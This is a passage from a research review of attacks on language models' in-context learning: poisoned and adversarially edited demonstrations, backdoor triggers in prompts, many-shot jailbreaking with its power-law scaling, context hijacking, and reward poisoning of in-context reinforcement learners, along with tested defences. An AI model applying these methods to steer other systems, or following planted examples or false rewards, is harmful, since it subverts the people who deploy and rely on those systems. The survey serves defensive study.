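2. It deletes each word of the demonstration in turn, measures the shift, and picks the five words whose removal causes the largest one.
3. It takes those five words one at a time, tries several synonyms for each, and keeps the synonym with the highest D before moving on.

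Other versions change up to five characters or add five tokens to the end of the text. The search never uses the correct answer. It moves the model's summary of the task away from its original position, in whatever direction the edits allow.

He and colleagues altered every text in the pool and then built prompts from five demonstrations drawn at random. Replacing words with synonyms cut Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 from 88.6% to 18.5%. This is strange because the task has only two labels, so guessing would get about half right. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model consistently picked the wrong label or gave answers that weren't labels.

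For comparison, they tried random labels, which lowered accuracy on SST-2 only to 82.1%. That roughly fits the Bayesian example, in which true and reversed labels cancel out. On a dataset with four emotion labels, where a random label is wrong three times in four, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.6%.

The attack was much less effective against GPT-4. With edits prepared on Llama2-7B, its most effective version reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, depending on the dataset. Ge and colleagues also found smaller effects on GPT models. In both studies, however, the attacker had to prepare the edits on a different model, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from the GPT models' larger size and how much from the mismatch.

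The attacker needs to control only part of the pool. When He and colleagues altered 10% of it, Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by more than 7 points, and when they altered 20%, it fell by 15. With five random demonstrations per prompt, about 41% of prompts contain at least one altered text at the 10% level and 67% at the 20% level, so one altered example must often have been enough to do harm.

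### Attacks that choose the answer

All of these attacks make a model less accurate, but an attacker would often prefer to cause a particular wrong answer. For example, the seller wanted an agent to buy from B.

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, added a few words to the end of each demonstration to make the model call every review positive. Their attacker has full access to the model and can calculate gradients, which show how each possible word would change the probability of the answer the attacker wants. In a later version of the paper that covers newer models, the attack cut LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from 81% to zero with eight demonstrations.

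Zhou and colleagues used the same method for jailbreaks, which get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Four demonstrations of harmful answers, with the extra words attached, raised the success rate on LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct from 2% to 62%. Demonstrations without specially chosen words had almost no effect on that model. But any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, even if it was useless.

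The model may not have learned anything false here. The extra words kept working when Zhou and colleagues attached them to different demonstrations, and they attribute the effect to the words drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. They also call the method a prompt injection attack. It may be closer to a static prompt attack placed inside the demonstrations.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, made better use of learning by example with ICLAttack. This method plants a backdoor, meaning behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They added an innocuous sentence about having watched a 3D film to some of the negative reviews in the prompt, and kept the labels correct. When a later review contained the same sentence, the model usually classified it as negative whatever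 else it said. In another version, the trigger is the wording of the template around a review. The attacker uses a different template for some negative examples and the final question, and leaves the user's own text unchanged.

A person who checked every label in these demonstrations would find no mistakes. The demonstrations fit the rule that the designers wanted, but they also fit the rule that reviews with the extra sentence are negative.

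The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 95.0%, which covers only the OPT family of models on three datasets: film reviews, offensive social media posts and news topics. The published results for the five OPT models tested on all three datasets average about 96%. Zhao and colleagues reported results for other families separately. On film reviews, the two versions of the attack succeeded 87% and 81% of the time against the largest model, Falcon-180B. They tested no commercial chatbots.

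The success rate is the percentage of texts with a different true label that the model gives the attacker's label when the trigger is in place. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the model did this with clean demonstrations. On the offensive posts, where most of the 100% scores occur, the OPT models got about a quarter of the answers wrong before any attack, so some of the successes may have been ordinary errors.

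The attack's success also depended on the trigger's position. The attack worked on OPT-6.7B 99.8% of the time when the trigger sentence came at the end of each review, 36% when it came at the start, and 20% when its position was random. Position should have mattered less if the model had learned that reviews with this sentence are negative. The model may instead have been copying the label that followed the same closing words earlier in the prompt.

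### Who can alter the demonstrations?

The attack matters only if someone other than the user can change the examples, because a user who types false examples into a chatbot mostly misleads themselves. The five studies make different assumptions about who that person is.

| Study | Attacker's position | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Can edit the demonstrations | Letters and words | The target model's scores for each answer |
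| Zhou and colleagues | Publishes the model | Words at the end of each demonstration | Full access to the target model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Runs the deployment | A trigger sentence or template | No access to its weights |
| He and colleagues | Can edit part of a dataset | Up to five words, characters or tokens | An open model as a stand-in |
| Ge and colleagues | Supplies the demonstrations | Variable names | Outputs and some internal data, or a stand-in |

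An attacker who publishes the model or runs the deployment has easier options, such as retraining the model or changing its answers before they reach the user. Altered demonstrations would mainly help that attacker avoid notice. The studies by Zhou and by Zhao therefore show what demonstrations can make a model do, but they provide little evidence of how much risk an ordinary company faces.

Ge and colleagues describe a more plausible route. A developer installs a free plugin that supplies good examples for a coding model. The plugin improves the results, so the developer has no reason to suspect it at first. It swaps in altered examples only when the user's code contains certain keywords.

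Shared prompt libraries present a similar risk because whoever writes a prompt chooses the demonstrations for every product that uses it. The writer can't fit them to each question, so the relevant results are those for unseen questions and unfamiliar models, where the attacks were weaker. A developer who read the prompt first would notice false labels but might miss small edits. Human annotators checked 100 of Wang and colleagues' successful attacks for each dataset and number of demonstrations, and judged about 90% to be coherent, grammatical and fluent.

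Outsiders have the best chance of tampering with a prompt's examples when a system looks them up automatically. *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (2023) distinguishes between using the same examples for all questions and choosing different ones for each. A system that chooses examples for each question usually searches a pool for ones that resemble it. If the pool includes customer reviews, support tickets or public code, anyone can contribute to it. In an example from He and colleagues, an attacker alters reviews of one brand.

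Lookup by similarity could also let an attacker succeed with far fewer bad examples. If a system draws five demonstrations at random from a pool of 10,000, a single bad example appears in one prompt out of 2,000 on average. If the system looks for similar texts instead, an attacker can write an example that closely resembles a certain type of question and may get it into nearly every prompt of that type. None of the five studies tested this. He and colleagues drew demonstrations at random, while Ge and colleagues had the attacker choose them by similarity. If an agent saves its own past tasks as examples, an attacker can also influence the pool by influencing the tasks.

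### Defences and their results

The simplest defence is to look for text that seems out of place. ONION, a filter that removes unusual words, did little against most of these attacks. It lowered the average success rate of Zhao and colleagues' trigger sentence on film reviews from 94% to 87%, and the rate for their altered templates rose slightly. Ge and colleagues found that ONION cut the success rate against StarChat from 22% to 12% when the prompt held one demonstration, but made almost no difference when it held five. Another filter, STRIP, lowered the five-demonstration rate from 50% to 42%.

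He and colleagues checked whether their edits raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On SST-2, average perplexity rose from 5.5 for clean texts to 6.7 with synonyms and 7.8 with added tokens. A filter strict enough to catch the synonyms would probably also reject many unaltered reviews.

Rewriting the demonstrations works better when the attack depends on exact wording. He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the altered texts before Llama2-7B read them. Accuracy on SST-2 recovered from 20% to 80% when the attack added tokens, but only from 19% to 52% when it substituted synonyms. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy on clean texts by about 5 points. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, translating the text into another language and back barely affected the trigger, because it was an ordinary sentence. A method called SCPD, which rewrites sentences in a set structure,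 reduced that attack's success from 94% to 68% but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by almost 13 points.

A third approach is to add clean demonstrations, which should help if the model's answer depends on the balance of examples in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues placed clean demonstrations either before or after the altered ones. On SST-2, four altered demonstrations cut LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative reviews from 92% to 8%. Adding clean ones raised it to 42% when they came before the altered ones and 44% when they came after. For Vicuna-7b, clean demonstrations raised accuracy from 19% to 70% when they came before, but didn't help at all when they came after.

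Against jailbreaks, by contrast, clean examples worked better just before the harmful request. With four altered demonstrations, clean examples in that position cut the attack's success rate on LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct from 62% to 9%. When they were placed at the front, the rate was slightly higher than without them, at 66%. The simple Bayesian calculation can't explain these effects of position, because it gives the same result regardless of the order of the evidence. Someone who used it to decide how many clean examples to add could get the number badly wrong.

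Clean examples were less effective against the backdoor. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, they lowered the trigger sentence's success rate from 94% to 84%. This would be expected if the clean examples didn't contain the trigger, because they would then provide no evidence against the attacker's rule. To counter the rule, the defender would need positive reviews that contain the trigger, not negative ones, and would therefore have to know what the trigger is.

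These tests probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attackers didn't adapt to them. An attacker who expected paraphrasing could search for edits that survive it. A company that uses a fixed set of demonstrations can protect them more dependably by checking them once and preventing later changes. That wouldn't work for a pool of demonstrations that grows with use.

### Newer models

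The newest model in any of the five studies is LLaMA3.1-8b, from 2024, and most are older. It resisted some of the earlier methods. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with a letter-changing attack modelled on the one by Wang and colleagues, using eight demonstrations, its accuracy on positive reviews in SST-2 fell from 97% to 84%, while its accuracy on negative ones rose from 81% to 86%. Zhou and colleagues' own attack, which uses gradients to guide its search, still worked on the model, although it needed more than two demonstrations to do serious damage.

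Tests of altered demonstrations on the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *DenialRAG* (2026), which studied false passages planted among the documents a system looks up. All five attacks it tested were less effective on frontier models than on cheaper ones. But newer models weren't always more resistant. The paper's own attack succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o, 69% on GPT-5.2 and 40% on GPT-5.5.

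One reason it suggests for the resistance is that stronger models rely more firmly on what they learned in training when a document contradicts it. That may not protect them from false demonstrations. A model has learned what "positive" means, but not whether a particular company files late deliveries under code A or code B. If the two codes start out equally likely, a single false example with the same nine-to-one strength makes the wrong one 90% probable.

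## 2023 to 2026: how the number of examples changes the result

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and examples in the prompt can weaken or strengthen that training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both effects in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The attacker in their tests is the user, who wants an answer the developer trained the model to withhold.

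### Weakening and strengthening refusals

Wei and colleagues tried to weaken refusals by showing each model up to 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then making a new harmful request. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of about 500 such requests. A dash means the prompt didn't fit in the context window or they didn't run the test.

| Harmful examples | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
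|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

GPT-4 almost never complied when given five examples but complied nearly half the time when given ten, so testing with only five would have missed the problem.

To strengthen refusals, they put one or two examples of a model refusing at the start of the prompt, then tested the model against other kinds of jailbreak. One jailbreak adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. Its success rate against Vicuna fell from 60% to 12% with one refusal example and to 4% with two. Against a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, two refusal examples cut the success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. The defence was also weaker when the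 attacker could fit the character string to a model that already had the refusal examples in its prompt. In that case, the average success rate on the three open models fell only from 65% to 40%.

Wei and colleagues also put harmful examples and examples of refusals in the same prompt. Adding two refusals to ten harmful examples reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 87% to 56%.

They explain why so few refusals can help by treating the model as a mixture of a harmful speaker, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful speaker's, it is enough to use

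k = (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

harmful examples, where Δ measures how clearly one example tells the two speakers apart. For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. Take λ = 1%, ε = 0.1 and examples with the nine-to-one strength of the reversed film reviews, so that Δ = ln 9. The formula then gives four harmful examples or two refusals. Refusals have the advantage because they push in the same direction as the safety training.

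The advantage is small, though. If better training made λ a hundred times smaller, the attacker would need six examples instead of four.

### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tried hundreds of harmful examples, which short context windows had previously ruled out. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024.

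On several tasks, the attack failed completely against Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. In one test, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give the harmful answers to yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

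The left side is zero if the model is certain to give the harmful answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. E means an average over many requests. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and C determines its intercept and α its slope.

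Suppose C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for a yes/no question. With 16 examples, the left side is 8/4 = 2, which gives a probability of about 14%. The probability rises to 37% with 64 examples and 61% with 256.

Harmless examples produced the same kind of curve on six ordinary tests, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning work in related ways. The shape of the curve isn't enough to show this, because they also found, through mathematical analysis, two different mechanisms that produce power laws.

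In experiments with mismatched topics, examples about discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from a mixture of other topics worked about as well as examples about deception. This makes sense if the model infers a rule from its prompt, since examples on one topic suggest an exception for that topic, while varied examples suggest complying with everything.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits a Bayesian version of the curve to Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the harmful behaviour is b + γN^β, where b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the first example and N is the number of examples. Because β is less than 1, each new example counts for less than the one before. In the case of the reversed film reviews, every example counted equally and three were enough to push the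 odds past even. With β = 0.5, it would take five. The resulting curve is S-shaped, so behaviour changes little at first and then quickly. The predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

### Why a higher intercept may not be enough

Anil and colleagues used the power law to judge defences. They found that ordinary safety training raised C but left α about the same. Training models specifically to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples had a similar result.

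With K = 0, the number of examples needed to lower the left side to T is (C/T)^(1/α). In the case above, T = 1 corresponds to a probability of 37% and requires 64 examples. Doubling C raises the number to 256. Halving α instead raises it to 4,096, and if α were zero, adding examples wouldn't help the attacker.

If each example takes 250 tokens, a 4,000-token window holds 16 of them and a million-token window holds 4,000. A model with C = 8 is fairly safe with the small window because the attacker runs out of room. With the large window, C would have to be about 126 to give the same protection. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a product with a limited window, but warn that an attacker can lower C again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

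*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning with a curve that has separate terms for the probability a model assigns to a task at the start and how efficiently it learns from examples. The curve fits GPT-2 models as well as existing scaling laws do. In these terms, safety training seems to have made harmful behaviour less likely at the start without making the model learn it more slowly.

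Changing the prompt worked better in one test. With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests involving deception. Adding refusal examples at the start of the prompt reduced this to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues didn't test whether the warnings made the model less useful.

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some harmless and some showing an appropriate reply after many bad examples. Given 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model replied appropriately 3% to 4% of the time, depending on which of two language models judged the replies. The retrained model did so at least 97% of the time.

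Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a filter that removes the markers separating the user's turns from the model's. Half of the attacks in their training data used imitation markers instead of the real ones, and they think this is why their training flattened the slope when the earlier training hadn't. The retrained model could learn a number pattern from examples as well as before. This is encouraging because Anil and colleagues had feared that a defence might damage ordinary in-context learning.

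The slope remained in some cases. On one set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the retrained model would start to fail at about 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times as many as they could test.

### Misleading a model with true statements

An attacker can also mislead a model without any false or harmful examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied context hijacking, in which true statements lead to a wrong answer, in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. GPT-2 models correctly name tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport, but they name basketball after repeatedly reading that Nadal is not good at basketball. The change took two repetitions with the 12-layer model, eight with the 24-layer model and 11 with the 36-layer model.

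To explain the effect of depth, Li and colleagues analysed a simpler problem. Each input x is a list of numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a boundary it falls. Training gives the model a rough estimate of the boundary, which it refines using the examples in its prompt. The misleading prompt repeats one example N times. This example closely resembles the question but lies just across the boundary, so its correct label is the opposite of the question's.

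They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on the examples, starting from what it remembers. A case with two numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the label is the sign of the first number, and the model remembers this perfectly as the weights w = (1, 0). It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score. For the question (0.42, 1), the score is 0.42, so the model correctly answers +1.

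The copied example is (0, 1), labelled −1 (the first number is actually slightly below zero). Its score is 0, and gradient descent moves the score closer to −1 by lowering the second weight. If each copy lowers that weight by 0.01, 50 copies change the weights to (1, −0.5). The score for the question falls to −0.08 and the answer becomes −1. All 50 examples were correct, but training on them made the answer depend on the second number, when the first number determines the label.

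Extra layers help because the best step size shrinks as the number of layers grows. With ten layers, each step is a tenth as large, and later steps change the weight less because earlier ones have already reduced the error. The second weight ends up at −0.40 instead of −0.5, so the answer stays correct. The one-layer model first fails at 43 copies and the ten-layer model at 54.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Li and colleagues' general upper limit on the error rate is

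c₁ − c₂(1 − Nd/(nL))^L,

where d is how many numbers each input contains and n is how many honest examples each training prompt contained. More copies raise the limit, while more layers or longer training prompts lower it. Their tests on small trained transformers showed the same pattern.

The formula also implies that extra layers soon stop helping. In the two-number case, even a model with unlimited layers would fail at 55 copies. The increase from two repetitions to 11 in GPT-2 is much larger than the formula predicts from depth, so depth may not fully explain it. The deeper GPT-2 models also have wider layers and more weights.

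### Are larger models easier to mislead?

Anil and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. When they compared Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones had a higher α and needed fewer examples before they started insulting users.

The two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues predicted how often a model gets a question wrong after reading a given number of true statements, and their theory varied only the number of layers. Anil and colleagues compared models by their total number of weights and measured how quickly bad behaviour became more likely.

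The examples also differ in what they support. The statement about basketball is compatible with tennis being Nadal's best sport, so a model that learned correctly from it would still answer "tennis". In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples consistently show the behaviour the attacker wants, so a model that learns from them faster will adopt it sooner. Both results could therefore be true of the same model. A consistent set of false delivery reports is more like the jailbreak, so a purchasing agent that learns better from its records might change sellers after fewer false reports.

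Model size is only one influence, however. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with 32 to 256 harmful examples. The attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22% to 39.5% over that range. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than either model, but the attack reached only 12.1% against it with 256 examples, and 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in safety training probably matter more than differences in size.

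### Newer defences and models

Chen and colleagues' defence adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. It cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example reduced the rate only to 58% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% when placed in the middle. Zhou and colleagues' clean examples had also worked better against jailbreaks when placed near the end of the prompt. The defence caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of them in one test, up from 9.0%, and the largest increase in any test was from 1.6% to 3.2%, for Qwen. But the study used only existing attacks, not ones designed to get around this defence.

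Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested more recent models for a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour on one topic spreads to unrelated ones. They gave models eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked a range of other questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to about 30% of them. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rate stayed below 1%.

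Grok 4.1 showed a smaller difference, about 11 percentage points with the financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Adding examples didn't always strengthen the effect. With the financial advice, the effect on Gemini was strongest at two to eight examples, then weakened because the model refused more often. A curve fitted to Claude 2.0 in 2024 therefore predicts the behavior of current models poorly.

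The difference between examples and documents matters when the attacker isn't the user, because such an attacker may be able to plant bad advice in a document or a tool's output but may not control how the system presents it. When Liu and colleagues had a system look up documents about extreme sports, some containing reckless advice, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 2.6% of questions on the topic. The rate rose to 54.5% when the prompt also told the model to continue the pattern in the documents.

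The effect of tool outputs varied by model. When instructed to continue the pattern, Gemini picked up bad behaviour from tool outputs about as readily as from what appeared to be its own earlier answers. Grok gave misaligned answers less than 2% of the time when the financial advice appeared in tool outputs, compared with 35% when it appeared as Grok's own earlier answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried a system message that told Gemini to treat the planted text as untrusted evidence. Without the message, two versions of the attack produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. Adding it reduced this to zero in 105 attempts for each combination of attack and topic. The researchers didn't test attacks optimised against the message or spread over several turns of a conversation.

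## 2025 and 2026: false rewards read from the context window

A model can also learn from rewards listed in its context window beside the actions that earned them, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. The model reads this record before each new action and tries to get higher rewards, while its weights stay fixed. Attacks on older systems put false rewards into a training process, but here a false reward can take effect the next time the model reads the record.

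### A model trained to learn from a record

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small transformer that reads a list of past steps followed by the current state, rather than text. Each step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The model outputs a probability for each possible action.

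Lee and colleagues trained it on a large collection of different tasks, such as bandit problems with randomly chosen average rewards. For each task they generated a record D of interactions, picked a state s and worked out the best action a* in that state. They then adjusted the weights θ to minimise

−log M_θ(a* | s, D_j), added up over records of every length j.

This number is small when the model M gives the best action a high probability. The best action differs from task to task, so the model can't memorise it and has to infer the task from the record.

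In use, DPT starts with an empty record. The program adds each action DPT picks, along with its reward, to the record, which DPT reads when it next chooses. On bandit problems with five actions, DPT did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, although Lee and colleagues never trained it to explore. Thompson sampling assigns a probability to each possible version of the task, draws a version according to those probabilities, and takes the best action for that version. Lee and colleagues proved that DPT behaves the same way under ideal conditions, which include a perfect fit to its training data.

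That makes it possible to calculate the effect of a false reward. Suppose the purchasing agent works like this and considers two equally likely cases: either seller A delivers well 90% of the time and B 60%, or the other way round. A good delivery from A is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so four in a row raise the odds of that case to about 5 to 1, and the agent picks A next with a probability of 84%. A bad delivery from A is four times as likely in the second case. If somebody changes one of the four reports from good to bad, the probability of picking A drops to 46%, so the agent's policy changes without any change to its weights.

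DPT learns quickly from a short record, so a single false entry might send it straight to the wrong place. Lee and colleagues tested it on finding a hidden goal in a 10 × 10 grid. They gave it a record of random moves that had earned a total reward of only 1.1 on average, and DPT went on to earn 61.5. If the record included a single step onto the goal, DPT went straight there.

### Training attackers and model together

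Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) attacked DPT and then tried to make it more robust. They first posted their paper, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, in June 2025 and later published it at the machine learning conference ICML. The attacker sees each true reward and, with probability ε, can replace it. The model receives only the resulting rewards, with no indication of which are false. The attacker tries to minimize the true reward the model earns, through whatever bad actions achieve this.

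Leaving out a similar term that limits how much the false rewards vary, the attacker maximises

−(true reward over the episode) − λ · max(0, ‖μ_φ − μ_R‖ − B).

Here μ_R lists the true average rewards, μ_φ lists the averages of the attacker's false rewards, and B is the budget for the length of the difference between the two lists. The budget is soft, because the attacker may exceed it but is penalized for doing so. With λ = 10, going one unit over the budget benefits the attacker if it reduces the model's reward by more than 10 units. Jun and colleagues had counted the total change to the rewards over time, but B applies only to the distance between the false and true averages.

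In the main test, B was 3 and the true averages of the five actions lay between 0 and 1. The attacker could subtract 2 from the best action's reward and add 1 to each of the others, a change with a length of √8, or about 2.8, which is within the limit. If it did this on 40% of steps, the best action's average would fall by 0.8 and the others would rise by 0.4. An action worth 0.9 would then seem to be worth 0.1, and one worth 0.5 would seem to be worth 0.9. The best action would always appear to be the worst, because it would lose 1.2 relative to the others and no two true averages differ by more than 1.

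A learner that accounted for possible tampering could detect this, because the best action's rewards would form two clusters, around 0.9 and −1.1, and no action in this task has a true average reward of −1.1.

Sasnauskas and colleagues didn't program a rule like that. They trained a more robust model, AT-DPT (adversarially trained DPT), against attackers that improved along with it:

1. They started with an ordinary DPT and 200 tasks, each with its own attacker.
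2. The model played 500 steps of every task while the attackers corrupted some of its rewards. The program kept a record with the false rewards for the model and one with the true rewards for the attacker.
3. Each attacker adjusted its false rewards to make the model earn less.
4. The program updated the model's weights so that it got better at predicting the truly best action from the corrupted record.
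5. Steps 2 to 4 then repeated, for 20 rounds in the main test.

This should teach the model how much to trust a reward. Suppose the purchasing agent had learned that somebody replaces a fifth of A's reports with bad ones. A bad report about A would then have a probability of 28% if A is the better seller and 52% if B is, a ratio of about two instead of four. After three good reports and one bad one, the agent would pick A with a probability of 65% instead of 46%. But it would also respond less to real bad deliveries, so this training can make a model worse when nobody is attacking it.

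### Results with five actions

The table shows the average regret over 500 steps when attackers had a budget of 3 and could replace 40% of rewards. For comparison, picking actions at random would give a regret of about 167, since the best of five randomly drawn average rewards is about 0.83 and a typical one is 0.5.

| Method | No attack | Random false rewards | Attacker trained on that method |
|---|---|---|---|
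| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

crUCB is a version of UCB designed to resist corruption. It discards the highest and lowest rewards for each action before averaging the rest, which helped only a little. AT-DPT did much better, and its extra training raised its regret without an attack by only 1.5. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested it against attackers from a different training run, so it hadn't met those particular attackers before.

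DPT had lower regret under attack than Thompson sampling, even though the two are equivalent in theory. The equivalence holds only for the kinds of records that DPT saw in training, which didn't include corrupted ones.

Surprisingly, random false rewards (middle column) did more damage to AT-DPT than attackers trained to hurt it. AT-DPT also did slightly worse than Thompson sampling against these random rewards. So the trained attackers hadn't found the most damaging attack available, and 24.2 isn't a worst case. AT-DPT seems to have learned to deal with the kind of false rewards its own attackers produced, but it could handle larger changes to rewards than it had trained on. A version trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 when the budget was 3 and 34.9 when it was 5.

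AT-DPT did best on a problem with ten actions whose rewards depended on two shared features. Its regret under attack was about 2.5, compared with about 35 for both a standard algorithm for such problems and a corruption-resistant version of it. The shared features probably helped, because a false reward for one action would conflict with the rewards for the others.

### Attackers that read the record

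All these attackers used a fixed change for each action. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained transformers as adaptive attackers, which read the model's past actions and true rewards before choosing each false reward.

Against an adaptive attacker, the AT-DPT trained against non-adaptive attackers lost almost all of its advantage over Thompson sampling, with a regret of 88.1 compared with 90.2. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1, but it raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3, and the regret against a non-adaptive attacker from 22.8 to 38.0. These figures are fairly uncertain, with 95% intervals of ±20 around 88.1 and ±9 around 21.3.

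Adaptive attackers could also do serious damage with fewer false rewards. When attackers could change only 10% of rewards, the adaptive one trained on Thompson sampling raised that algorithm's regret to 91.0, compared with 27.4 for a non-adaptive attacker. So the share of false rewards in a record is a poor measure of the harm they can do.

### Finding a goal under attack

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested the models on tasks in which each action affects the next state. In a 5 × 5 grid, the model earned 1 for each step it spent on one square and 2 for each step on another. The attacker could add 1 to a reward, subtract 1 or leave it unchanged. With 40% of steps open to attack, DPT's total reward over 200 steps fell from 306.8 to 143.5, while AT-DPT's fell from 267.4 to 242.2. Without attacks, AT-DPT earned about an eighth less than DPT.

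Natural policy gradient, an older method that updates its weights as it learns, also held up well, falling from 241.7 to 228.9. But it needed 100 episodes of practice in each grid, whereas AT-DPT could start in a new grid with an empty record.

In one example from the middle of training, the attacker raised the reward on the better square from 2 to 3. A simple reward-maximiser would have had even more reason to stay there, but the model had not encountered a reward of 3 in its original training, and it settled on the worse square. After another round of training, the change no longer affected its choice. An unfamiliar reward can evidently mislead a transformer even when it favours the right action.

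The last test used Miniworld, a 3D environment in which the model sees small images and has to find the correct box among four of different colours. Attackers trained against each model cut DPT's reward from 110.0 to 70.2 and AT-DPT's from 112.7 to 104.8. The 95% intervals for the two models' rewards under attack almost overlap. Against the attacker trained on AT-DPT, PPO, another method that updates its weights, did slightly better than AT-DPT when only 10% of steps could be attacked, but clearly worse at 40%.

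It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a commercial agent. The transformer in the bandit tests had only four layers and represented each input with 32 numbers. Training it also required the best action for every task, which people running a real business may not know. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of these best actions with the second-best, AT-DPT's regret rose to 41.2 under attack and 25.9 without one.

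The attackers also only had to reduce the model's reward, which is a simpler goal than many real attackers would have. Seller B, for example, wants the agent to choose B. If B is almost as good as A, an attack that wins B every order would cause very little regret, and a test that measures only regret would barely detect it.

### Do language models learn from rewards in their prompts?

Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that their work is relevant to language models because these models can also learn from rewards in context. They cite Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), who tested this on classification tasks in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. In one task, Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's question and has to name its category, without a list of the 77 options. After each guess, feedback in the prompt shows whether the guess was right, but not the correct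 category.

Monea and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 6.2% to 72.2% over about 10,000 questions without changing its weights. They stored only the model's correct guesses and put a random tenth of them in each prompt. When they included all past guesses, right and wrong, the models mostly failed to learn. The random selection helped because seeing different examples each time led the model to try different answers.

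They also tested false and missing feedback on Llama 3.1 8B, again with a random tenth of the stored guesses in each prompt. The table gives its final accuracy on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 categories. The model started at 17.2% on Banking77 and 24.6% on CLINC150.

| Past guesses and feedback in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
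| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All guesses, 10% of feedback inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All guesses, all feedback inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |

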